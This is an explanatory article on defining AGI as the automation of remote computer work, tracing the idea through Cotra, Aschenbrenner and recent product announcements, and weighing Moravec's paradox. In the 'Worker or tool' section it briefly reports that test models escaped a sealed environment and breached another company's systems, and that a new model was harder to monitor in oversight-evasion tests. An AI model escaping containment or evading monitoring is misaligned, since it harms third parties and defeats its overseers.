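# Automation of remote work as a milestone for AGI

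## What it would mean for AI to do any job done through a computer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would match or exceed people across nearly all intellectual work. It has no agreed definition. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives an early one in its briefing *AGI*. That definition, from 1997, described systems fit for almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Others have followed, and a system can meet one definition while failing another.

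Many forecasters now prefer to define AGI by the jobs it can do, without reference to intelligence. In the simplest version, AI reaches the milestone when it can do any job that a person can do entirely through a computer and an internet connection, and do it as well as people who do that job for a living. People who use this definition differ on the details, such as whether "any" means every job or nearly every one. FutureSearch, which tracks how AI forecasters change their minds, compares them using a looser definition, under which most purely cognitive labour must be automatable at better quality, speed and cost than humans offer. It concedes that some forecasters fit this definition only roughly.

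### A week of remote accounts work

One example is an imaginary accounts clerk who works from home for a company that sells kitchen equipment to restaurants. The clerk's duties come from the entry for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

On Monday the clerk opens an inbox full of supplier invoices, some of them crooked photographs of paper. For each one, the clerk finds the matching purchase order and types the amount, the date and an account code into the accounting software. On Tuesday one invoice bills for twelve fryers, but the purchase order and the delivery note both show ten. The clerk rings the supplier, explains the mismatch and asks for a credit note. The clerk then has to decide whether to pay for the ten fryers now, because the supplier is small and the company depends on it, or hold the whole payment until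 the paperwork is right.

On Thursday the clerk reconciles the bank statement against the ledger. A payment of $1,940 has arrived with no reference, and the clerk suspects it came from a bistro that owes $1,946 and usually rounds down. The clerk confirms this by email. On Friday the clerk sends the manager a list of overdue accounts and answers questions about it on a video call.

Few of these tasks are difficult on their own, but the week mixes reading, arithmetic, phone manners and small judgements about money, as the real occupation does. Among the clerks O*NET surveyed, 94% use email and 86% talk on the telephone every day. Sixty per cent make daily decisions that affect other people or their employer's money or reputation, and 81% call exactness extremely important.

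For a bookkeeping clerk's job, the milestone would require an AI that could take over the clerk's inbox, logins and phone line, report to the same manager, and keep the books in order month after month. Khoja, following Leopold Aschenbrenner, uses the term "drop-in remote worker" in *AI and Its Consequences* for an AI that a company could onboard and manage like a new hire, without rebuilding the workplace around it. Because the milestone covers any job done through a computer, the AI would also have to do the work of translators, tax advisers and engineers who work only on drawings.

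### Tasks and jobs

A task is one piece of work with a recognisable result, such as reconciling September's bank statement. A job is a set of tasks assigned to one person. O*NET lists 28 tasks for an accounts clerk, 13 of them core and 15 supplemental.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, treats tasks as a more basic unit than jobs, because different professions often share the same tasks and automation rarely makes a whole occupation obsolete at once. Instead, the set of tasks that machines can perform usually keeps growing. Tasks are also much easier to test than jobs, so most evidence about AI and work is about tasks.

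Automating every task that currently makes up a job may not automate the job itself. Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* warns that once some tasks disappear, the remaining ones may expand or new ones may emerge, changing the character of the job. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a writer tested AI agents on three tasks from his own work: rebuilding an interactive web page for an economic model, writing an article, and moving a finished article from one publishing system to another. He argued that he could keep his job even after AI mastered all three, because he would spend his time on whatever AI still did badly. If AI wrote better questions for the group's podcast, for instance, the scarce skill would become asking good follow-ups during the recording.

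The economists Garicano, Li and Wu give a more formal account of why the bundle matters in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*. They point out that "labor markets price jobs, not tasks", and that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how costly it is to separate its tasks. The kitchen-equipment clerk's work shows why separating them can be costly. On Thursday the clerk understands an odd line in the ledger because of Tuesday's phone call about the fryers. If the two tasks were split between a machine and a person, someone would have to pass that knowledge from one to the other.

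AI may make it easier to hand work from one person to another. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) reviews theory in which firms decide which tasks belong in a job by weighing the gains from specialisation against the difficulty of coordination. In that theory, AI can split and regroup jobs even if it doesn't fully automate any task. Anyone judging the milestone therefore has to account for jobs changing, since a clerk's job in three years may not be the one O*NET describes now.

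### Automatable and automated

The milestone usually concerns whether work is automatable, meaning that AI could do it to the required standard once someone set it up. Such work is not automated until AI does it in practice and people no longer do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, counts an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and its instructions to respondents include "think feasibility, not adoption".

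*Beliefs about Bots* (2025), an experiment on how employers plan for AI, gave participants a score for each occupation, which was the percentage of its core tasks that current technology could perform fully automatically. If software could do 11 of the accounts clerk's 13 core tasks, the clerk would score about 85%. The score gives every core task the same weight, however many hours it takes, and an employer could still need a clerk at 85%. According to the same paper, employment has grown in some highly automatable professions, and demand, regulation and skill shortages are reasons why technical feasibility alone does not determine adoption.

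Steve Newman's essay *Beyond the Turing Test* lists further reasons why AI may not replace workers as soon as it can do their tasks. The task may be part of a larger job that AI cannot do, the employer may distrust an unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses, or the law may require a licensed person. Newman also raises a less often mentioned possibility, that some employers may replace workers before AI equals them because it is cheap, fast and available all night. He expects this to happen in relatively few jobs. Since replacement can come early or late, whether employers have replaced workers is imperfect evidence of whether AI can do the work.

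### Remote work and office work

Remote work here means work that a person can do entirely through a computer and an internet connection, wherever they do it now. An accounts clerk who commutes to an office and spends the day in a spreadsheet is doing remote work. Epoch AI raises the possibility that a large share of people go to the office mainly for a small gain in productivity, though they could do their tasks anywhere. If so, counting only the people who now work from home would miss much of the work the milestone covers.

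Going by job title leads to the opposite mistake. In O*NET's data, clerks also bank cash and cheques and operate copy machines, and 67% have face-to-face discussions every day. The discussions can move to video, and the copying disappears if the documents are digital, but someone still has to take the cash to the bank. A fully remote job is one in which every duty is remote work. The imaginary clerk has such a job, but a clerk who banks the week's cash in person each Friday does not, even if 38 of their 40 hours are remote work.

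Whether a task counts as remote work also depends on how much loss of quality is acceptable. During the pandemic, for example, many doctors saw patients by video, but Epoch AI notes that the care may have been worse.

### Models and agents

In everyday talk, "AI" can mean several things that a test has to distinguish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates the difference between a model and a system with GPT-5 and ChatGPT. GPT-5 is a model that processes text, images and audio, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

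An agent is an AI system that uses software tools over many steps to reach a goal. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes a broader definition from the International Organization for Standardization, in which an agent is an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. That definition arguably includes thermostats, so the narrower one is more useful for office work. An agent in the narrower sense depends on its scaffold, the software around a model that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

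A model can tell a clerk which account code suits an invoice pasted into a chat window, but replacing the clerk would take an agent that opens the inbox unprompted, posts the entry, writes to the supplier, and remembers the supplier's reply days later. Two agents built on the same model can differ greatly in how well they do this. An agent may fail to reconcile the accounts because the model is too weak or because nobody gave it access to the bank statement, and only the first kind of failure is evidence against the job being automatable.

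### Why people want a milestone about work

Arguments about machine intelligence have rarely been settled. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013), Allen Newell and colleagues thought in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Computers later beat the best players without becoming generally capable. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a text conversation, has a different weakness. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng observes that programs in the Loebner Prize, a contest based on the test, needed simulated typing errors to fool the judges.

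Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which programs would have to be able to do the jobs that people do. According to MIRI, he first required programs to perform the jobs, then required only that they be able to automate them, partly because many jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy whip making did. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces a sample of occupations from Nilsson that includes proofreader, computer programmer, dishwasher and roofer's helper. Of these four, only the first two would fall within a milestone limited to remote work.

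Newman asks whether a computer can "hold down a job". Mustafa Suleyman proposes a single long assignment in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*. An AI gets $100,000 and a few months to make $1 million on a retail website, with a human approving some steps and signing the documents. Its profit would also depend on luck and the market. Ng's test is closer to ordinary employment. A judge designs several days of work to be done on a computer with a browser and video-call software, and keeps the plan secret beforehand. The judge might train the AI as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls with continuing feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

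Remote work suits this approach because employers and clients already judge it by the work they receive. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI the same way. They collected freelance projects, each with a brief, the input files and a paid professional's finished work, and had human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. They had first tried detailed scoring lists but found them inadequate, because a design could satisfy the items on the list and still fall short of professional standards.

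Employers' experience applies only partly to AI. An interview works because a person who answers one set of questions well can probably do related things too. Newman cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warns that this inference fails for AI, whose competence may be extraordinarily narrow. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, makes the same point about exams, whose designers assume that everyone taking them has the basic features of human intelligence. A trial period is safer because it samples the job itself. But Newman sees no way to design a self-contained trial project for jobs that consist largely of dealing with colleagues or customers.

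*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* objects that the bar is too high. It argues that "anything a human can do on a computer" sounds like ordinary ability but is far more than that, because people vary so much. This is correct, since no accounts clerk could also work as a patent lawyer and an animator. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described a standard that sounds more modest, the equivalent of a median human whom you could hire as a remote coworker (quoted in Coursera's *What Is AGI versus AI*). But employers hire people who are good at the particular job, and an AI that is to replace those people has to match them in each job. The milestone is therefore best read as a standard for replacing a remote workforce, and a system could fall short of it while being more widely capable than any single person.

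### The steps in judging it

Deciding whether AI has reached the milestone takes several kinds of evidence. Their order matters because a vague definition or an inaccurate count makes every conclusion that depends on it unreliable.

1. **Fix the wording.** Before looking at any results, state which jobs count, how good and how cheap the AI must be, and whether being able to do the work is enough.
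2. **Count the work covered.** Go through occupations and their tasks to find how many jobs are fully remote, what wages they carry, and how much their automation could add to economic output.
3. **Test tasks.** Give agents separate pieces of real work, such as a month of invoices to match, and compare the results with a professional's.
4. **Test whole jobs.** Put an agent in the clerk's place for weeks, with a manager, interruptions and instructions that change halfway through.
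5. **Check workplaces.** Find out whether companies hand accounts work to AI and stop employing people to do it. This evidence arrives late, but a clever demonstration cannot fake it.
6. **Forecast.** If AI has not yet reached the milestone, estimate when it will from the trend in the tests and from the judgement of people with good records.
7. **Note what is excluded.** Somebody still has to count the fryers in the warehouse, and some restaurant owners will want to settle a disputed bill with a human being.

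## Where the idea of the drop-in remote worker came from

Nilsson's employment test covered dishwashers as well as programmers. The version limited to computer work came from AI forecasting, where people wanted a description of a powerful system specific enough to make numerical estimates about. It began as a benchmark for forecasts, and nobody planned to build the system it described. Within six years, companies were selling AI described in much the same way, and a few prominent people had announced that AGI was here.

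### Cotra's virtual professional

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report called *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*. She defined transformative AI as AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution, which she quantified as economic growth ten times faster than today's. An economy that now doubles every 25 years would double every two and a half, so annual growth would rise from about 3% to about 32%. Defining transformative AI by its effects let her avoid arguing over whether AGI would be one program or many, or whether a machine could love. When Filan (2021) interviewed her about the report, she conceded that this definition lacks concreteness.

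In the interview, Cotra called the "virtual professional" a "virtual human", meaning a system that could do the range of things a human worker can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She believed such a system would be enough to bring about the tenfold speed-up if someone trained it today.

It also gave her a way to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. A human brain can already do a remote worker's job, so she started from a colleague's estimate of the brain's computing power, roughly 10^15 operations a second. She divided this by ten because a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person, then multiplied by about a hundred because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. The result was a model that would use ten times the brain's computing power, and from that she could extrapolate the computation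 needed for training. As Epoch AI explains in its guide to the report, the method treats computing power as the main bottleneck, so it uses the date when training becomes affordable as a proxy for the date when the AI arrives. The resulting estimates of training computation spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, and Cotra thought people should remain very uncertain after reading them.

She did not expect anyone to build exactly this system. She thought a virtual human was sufficient for transformative AI but not quite necessary, because real AI might be superhuman at some things, have gaps in others, and still transform the economy.

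By November 2023, the automation of remote work had gone from being a yardstick to being the event that people forecast. In a written dialogue, Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil (then at Epoch AI) each estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. Their medians ranged from about four years to several decades. The definition no longer included economic growth or required employers to adopt the AI.

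Kokotajlo and Erdil also looked for something smaller to bet on. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who did not write code, had many ideas for machine-learning experiments and nobody to build them. He thought AI assistants would probably be able to do this engineering within four years, while Erdil thought they probably would not be able to within fifteen. A critic who joined the discussion said language models lacked the lasting memory and the ability to work by trial and revision that a week-long software project needs. Kokotajlo agreed that AGI would require both, but he expected significant progress on them within one to three years.

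### Aschenbrenner's essay

*From GPT-4 to AGI*, published in June 2024, describes how AI developers would close that gap. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, wrote it as the first part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Much of it extrapolates trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. The remote worker comes from a third source of progress, which he called "unhobbling".

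The idea is that a model has abilities that go unused when it is run in the usual way. Aschenbrenner asks the reader to imagine having to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Most people would fail, though many could solve it on paper. Language models had to answer this way until developers began prompting them to reason step by step. Giving a model tools or a better scaffold removes similar limitations.

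Aschenbrenner had some numbers to support this. On METR's tasks for agents, the base version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, succeeded 5% of the time. The released version, which had further training, succeeded 20% of the time, and better training, tools and scaffolding raised the same base model's success rate to nearly 40%. On a benchmark of real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% unaided and between 14% and 23% inside Devin, an early coding agent. These results show that further training, tools and scaffolding can greatly improve a model's performance. They are weaker evidence that such improvements can enable a model to do a whole job, and Aschenbrenner himself expected to need somewhat better base models too.

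He thought three changes would turn the chatbot of 2024 into a remote worker.

**Onboarding.** He compared GPT-4 to a smart new hire who had arrived five minutes earlier and had not yet read the company's documents or old messages, or spoken to the team. He proposed solving this with a long context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in GPT-3 to more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a window that size, an AI starting at the kitchen-equipment company could first read years of supplier correspondence, and might learn from it that the bistro rounds its payments down.

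Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so a 40-hour week of thought comes to 240,000 tokens and several months to millions. The models of 2024 could use only hundreds of tokens coherently, which he equated with a few minutes of thinking. He proposed to lengthen this by teaching them to plan, notice their own errors and try again, perhaps with a small amount of reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results).

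ChatGPT was like a person shut in a box who could communicate only by text. Aschenbrenner expected models that handle images and sound to use a computer as people do, including joining video calls, sending email and using the company's existing software.

The second of these was the hardest to believe. One critic objected at the time that "keep the model on track for millions of tokens" restates the problem without solving it, and that long context windows had already arrived but helped less than expected. OpenAI's o3 model partly answered the objection within months, showing by the end of 2024 that using more computation when answering could greatly improve reasoning. The critic conceded that Aschenbrenner seemed to have known more than he could say.

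Aschenbrenner also predicted that the economic value of AI would jump with the drop-in worker, because such a worker would fit into the workplace as it is. Companies get little from a half-capable AI until they have rebuilt their workflows around it, which is slow and tedious, so he thought they might still be struggling to fit in the weaker systems when the drop-in worker arrived.

He used two standards for AGI. In one place he expected it to automate "basically all cognitive jobs", by which he meant all jobs that could be done remotely. In another, he meant an AI that could fully do his own job or his friends' jobs, the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The first standard covers much more work, but he could treat the two as nearly the same because he believed that automated AI researchers would quickly remove any remaining obstacles. Someone who doubts this has to decide which standard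 to apply.

It is unclear whether Aschenbrenner coined "drop-in remote worker" or took it from someone else, but the phrase is now associated with him. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, opened a play-money prediction market titled *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* He promised to resolve it by Aschenbrenner's verdict, or by his own judgement if Aschenbrenner gave none. One participant objected that Aschenbrenner had a modest incentive to confirm his own prediction.

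### From forecast to product

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He avoided the term AGI and wrote of "powerful AI", which would have "all the 'interfaces' available to a human working virtually", including text, audio, video, control of a mouse and keyboard, and access to the internet. Like Aschenbrenner's worker, this AI would take on assignments lasting days or weeks and ask for clarification when needed.

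Amodei's standard of work is far higher, though. Cotra's virtual human did a remote job about as well as the person who held it, while Amodei's AI would surpass the most capable people in the world, run in millions of copies, and work at ten to a hundred times human speed. An AI could therefore match every remote employee and still fall well short of Amodei's description. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets that description to mean that powerful AI could automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, but perhaps not all at once, because there might not be enough computing power to run that many copies.

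Others took up the idea without using the phrase. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said purely cognitive jobs done remotely by computer were particularly vulnerable, according to Outsource Accelerator's *DeepMind co-founder predicts end of remote work in cognitive job shift*. Epoch AI asked what would happen to the economy if AI automated only remote work. In 2025 Erdil and two colleagues from Epoch AI founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces where AI developers can train and test agents. Its stated aim is to automate all work.

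Products followed, with mixed results. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser for the customer. In an interview that 张 reported in Chinese in *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman：AI已能生成新知识*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said that the model behind Operator had been just below the threshold of usefulness, slow and inaccurate enough to be painful to use. By mid-2026, Anthropic was selling Claude Tag, an AI that companies install in the workplace chat program Slack. Employees give it work by tagging it in a conversation, as they would a colleague. Anthropic advised customers to "brief it like a capable new hire".

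### Worker or tool

Some people think developers should not try to build AI that works like an employee, who takes an assignment, decides how to do it and comes back when it is done. Developers with that aim may build AI that acts more independently than is wise, when a set of narrower services would meet the need more safely. The researcher Eric Drexler has argued for building AI as services of this kind.

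An automated service might match invoices to purchase orders and flag any that don't agree, leaving the rest to a person. A drop-in remote worker would also call the supplier and decide whether to pay. If the service misread a delivery note, a person would see a mistaken flag, whereas a drop-in worker that made the same error might already have paid the invoice.

The usual reply is that both pictures are useful and people should be able to switch between them. People who think of AI as a mere tool tend to underestimate it, and some users find that they collaborate better with an AI they treat as a near-equal. Another criticism is that employers who ask for an artificial person to fill a job can overlook simpler solutions, because a job is one company's habitual way of meeting a need. For instance, if suppliers sent their invoices in a standard electronic form, much of the clerk's Monday work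 would disappear without an agent.

Two disclosures by OpenAI have strengthened the worry about independence. In July 2026 the company disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sealed test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also acknowledged that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. The worker metaphor is probably not to blame, since customers will pay for finished work whatever the system is called. But the disclosures show that independence carries risks, which a definition based only on the quality of the work leaves out.

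It may also be wrong to picture a single AI taking over each job. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive as societies of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any single model. In that case a company could stop needing an accounts clerk without any one AI having replaced the clerk. This would meet Nilsson's second wording, which required only that programs be able to automate the jobs, but it might not meet a strict reading of "drop-in".

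### Announcements that AGI has arrived

On 9 July 2026 the technology writer Daniel Miessler wrote in *I Think AGI Just Happened* that he was 85% sure Claude Tag had met his definition of AGI, "an AI system that can replace an average knowledge worker" (Miessler, 2026). He based this view on Anthropic's documentation and a company webinar. In his main example, which is imaginary, a manager is about to fire Chris, who has been an administrator for 13 years. The manager asks Claude to read all of Chris's emails and meeting transcripts and take over his tasks, and 37 minutes later Claude has scheduled them all. Miessler gives no example of a company that did this and then compared Claude's work with the employee's.

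Miessler argues that AI could already do such work months before Claude Tag, but only for companies whose specialists spent weeks gathering context and connecting systems. Claude Tag, he says, removed that labour. Aschenbrenner had expected the integration problem to go away once the worker was good enough, whereas Miessler thinks the worker was already good enough and integration was holding it back. Even if Miessler is right about Chris, "an average knowledge worker" is a lower bar than any job done through a computer, and replacing a coordinator is no evidence that the same system could replace a tax adviser.

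The best-known announcement came on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Brockman ended a briefing for reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, Constantin (2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there." Horne (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* that the company did not officially call the model AGI.

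It is unclear what standard Brockman had in mind. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, judges the launch by that definition. Constantin instead gives OpenAI's definition as systems generally smarter than humans. Brockman himself called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The term once had legal consequences under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman said it no longer triggered anything in a contract.

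His most specific argument was about computer use. OpenAI's founders had talked from the start about an agent that would see pixels and use a keyboard and mouse, and he told Franzen and other reporters that Astra was the first to do this in an extremely useful way. In the interview that 张 covered, he said Astra had achieved an early dream of an AI that could help with anything a person can do on a computer. This is close to the remote-work milestone, but with a large difference, because an AI can help with every task in the clerk's week while the company still employs the clerk.

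Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) chose the term "proto-AGI". He accepted that Astra was a real advance in using computers and acting independently, but saw no public evidence that it outperformed people at most economically valuable work. He read Brockman's remark as a historical claim that people can confirm only in retrospect.

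OpenAI's charter doesn't exclude manual work from its test for AGI, so an AI that could fill every remote job would still fail the test if those jobs made up less than half of valuable work.

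## Why forecasters set physical work aside

A definition of AGI that includes manual work depends on robots as well as software. AI cannot do every job until both are ready, so a forecast for "every job" may really be a forecast of when robots will be ready. Suppose software could do all desk work by 2030, but robots could not replace roofers until 2050. The forecast would be 2050, and that date alone would not show that desk work could be automated twenty years earlier.

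Epoch AI gave a similar reason in 2024 for studying remote work separately: AI might take over much knowledge work before physical work. Capable virtual assistants already existed, while robots that could clean a whole suburban house still looked years away. Whether that order will hold depends on why robots are behind. The usual explanation is Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are easy for people but hard for machines, while formal reasoning is the reverse.

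### Moravec's paradox

The name comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

He had watched this happen. In a later paper, *The Universal Robot*, he describes how laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Their reasoning programs already worked about as well and as fast as first-year college students, but the programs that controlled the arms took hours to find and pick up a few blocks from a table, and often failed completely.

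Moravec also tried to measure the gap. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits, finishing in 1873, but a mistake made every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits in a few months. Moravec judged the average computer of his day to be a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense. The two extremes differ by a factor of a trillion. These figures are rough, but he had some basis for them. He compared the nerve circuits of the retina with machine-vision programs and estimated that matching one retina would take a billion calculations a second, which then required a leading supercomputer.

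Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, animals depended on seeing and moving well to survive, and natural selection organised large parts of the brain to do both very efficiently. People don't notice how good they are at it, because everyone else is good at it too and most of the work is unconscious. Someone who catches a set of keys, for example, cannot explain how. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so selection has had little time to improve it, and people do it slowly and with effort. A machine therefore has to match a much older and more refined human skill to pick up chess pieces than to choose the moves.

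Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, compared human calculation to making small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which a person can do only by concentrating hard enough to still the water. He compared a calculator to a shallow pan, where ripples are easier to make.

A skill's evolutionary age cannot fully explain why it is hard to automate. Communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) adds a second condition, that doing the task better must have made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Selection for communication, however, was weak until human culture began to develop quickly, because an animal gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species communicates badly.

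Erdil also offers an explanation for why people misjudge difficulty. We call a task hard when the best people are far better at it than the average person, but long and heavy selection for an ability makes people alike in it. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as a neighbour's, whereas one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. Erdil derives a rough rule for forecasters: given equal training, the further the best people are ahead of the median, the earlier AI should automate the task. Some tasks fit the rule poorly. Few people could match an Olympic gymnast after any amount of training, yet gymnastics is unlikely to be automated early. Erdil treats the rule as one signal among many.

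On this basis he expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering and digital art relatively early, and to help with much of senior management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. He warned that this division differs from the one between remote and in-person work. Teachers and pharmacists mostly work in person, but their jobs demand little dexterity. A milestone limited to remote work still excludes them, because forecasters can check whether a job is done "through a computer" much more easily than whether it is done "without much dexterity".

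### Data, copies and mistakes

The case for separating physical from remote work rests partly on evolution and partly on what AI learns from. By Erdil's estimate, the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information and the brain's connections about 100 terabytes. The genome is far too small to contain a person's skills, so evolution must have given people a good way to learn them. AI systems generally learn less from each example than people do, and developers make up for this with vastly more examples.

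Training on examples works where the examples exist. People have written an enormous amount of text, and programmers have put their code in public repositories. Much of an accounts clerk's work is also already on a computer, in invoices, ledgers and emails to suppliers. Nobody has kept a comparable record of how hard a plumber turns a fitting to loosen it.

Simulation could supply some of what is missing. Moravec imagined a kitchen robot that would practice making beef stroganoff many times in a simulated kitchen, learning where it tended to bang its elbow, before it cooked the real thing. But he thought building the simulator would take a large community of patient researchers, since it would have to include details such as the force needed to turn a tap.

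Software is also much easier to reproduce than robots. A developer can train a model once and run as many copies as its computers can support, an advantage Erdil (2025) calls "train once, deploy many" in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. Robots can share software in the same way, but a factory has to make the motors, battery and hands for each one.

Mistakes in physical work are also often harder to undo. Someone can reverse an invoice that an agent posts to the wrong account, but nobody can undo the injury when a robot drops a fryer on a warehouse worker's foot. This makes robots harder to train as well as to use. An agent can fail ten thousand times in a copy of the accounting software without harming anyone, while a robot that learns by failing breaks things, and each attempt takes real time. Some office mistakes are irreversible too, since money that an agent pays to a fraudster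 may never be recovered.

### Easy and hard work inside the office

Moravec listed common sense among the things computers did badly, and office work requires it constantly. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* applies Moravec's paradox to work at a computer, where agency and common sense have remained difficult for AI even as its reasoning has improved. If that is right, some remote jobs could be much harder to automate than others.

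Erdil makes this an argument about cost. He thinks AI went quickly from doing a task at all to doing it far faster and more cheaply than a person mainly on tasks that the human brain does badly. People often assume this will happen with any task. Computers may be billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but by his estimate they are only about a thousand times faster at translation. On the longer research assignments that agents had begun to do in 2025, the advantage was less than tenfold.

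The way agents work explains some of this. To translate a letter, a model reads it and writes the translation. To sort out the bill for twelve fryers, an agent has to open and read the purchase order, decide what to look at next, open the delivery note, compare the two and write to the supplier. It may generate many words of reasoning before each step, and all of that reasoning takes computing power.

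Erdil supports the argument by comparing the revenue from AI chips with the output of people. He assumes the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, the same figure Cotra started from, which is roughly the processing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. In early 2025 the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year in revenue for each H100 or its equivalent, close to the world's average economic output per person. The comparison is only loose evidence about productivity, because revenue measures what customers pay, which can be far less than what the work is worth to them, and because developers use many of their chips for training.

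The supply of chips could also limit how many remote workers AI replaces at first. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations a second. At 10^15 operations a second per brain, that is equivalent to four million brains. Erdil expects AI to need, at first, at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. If so, those chips could have replaced at most four million people, even if nobody had used them for anything else. He accepts that AI may later do much more work with the same computing power, perhaps after it has automated most of the economy.

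Erdil's figures date from April 2025, and OpenAI's agents have since gone from Operator, which was painful to use, to GPT-6 Astra, which Brockman calls extremely useful. This suggests that AI's advantage on such tasks has grown, but greater usefulness doesn't establish what the agents cost. Cheaper translation wouldn't refute Erdil either, because his claim is about whichever tasks AI has only just learned to do.

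The relevant figure is the cost of a finished piece of work that the employer accepts. Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour and takes 20 minutes to settle a disputed invoice, which comes to $10. An agent takes 4 minutes and uses $2 of computing, but gets only 60% of disputes right. The clerk spends 5 minutes checking each one, which costs $2.50, and redoes the 40% that are wrong, which adds an average of 8 minutes and $4. The total is $8.50 and 17 minutes, a saving of 15% on both.

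In this invented case, making computing free would cut the cost to $6.50. Raising the agent's success rate to 95% instead would cut it to $5 and reduce the time from 17 minutes to 10. The price of running a model can therefore be a poor guide to whether the model is cheaper than a worker, particularly on long tasks that somebody has to check.

### Whether the paradox predicts anything

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks people in AI repeat Moravec's paradox without ever having tested it. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026), he writes that a test would involve rating how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting one rating against the other. The result would depend on which tasks were in the sample, and he argues that AI researchers talk about only two of the four possible kinds.

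| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Noughts and crosses; measuring how bright an image is | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting share prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Playing football interests researchers because people prove that it is possible, and web search interests them because it is so useful. They take noughts and crosses for granted and have made almost no progress on predicting share prices, so they rarely discuss either. Anyone who looks only at football and web search will conclude that what is hard for people is easy for machines. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* makes a related criticism, that a task's difficulty for people is unrelated to its difficulty for machines, rather than inversely related.

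Narayanan also gives vision as a counterexample. It was a standard illustration of the paradox until about 2012 and 2013, when AI became dramatically better at recognising objects. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but had not yet thought of running them on graphics chips. Robotics could change just as fast, so Narayanan calls it false comfort to assume that manual workers have plenty of time.

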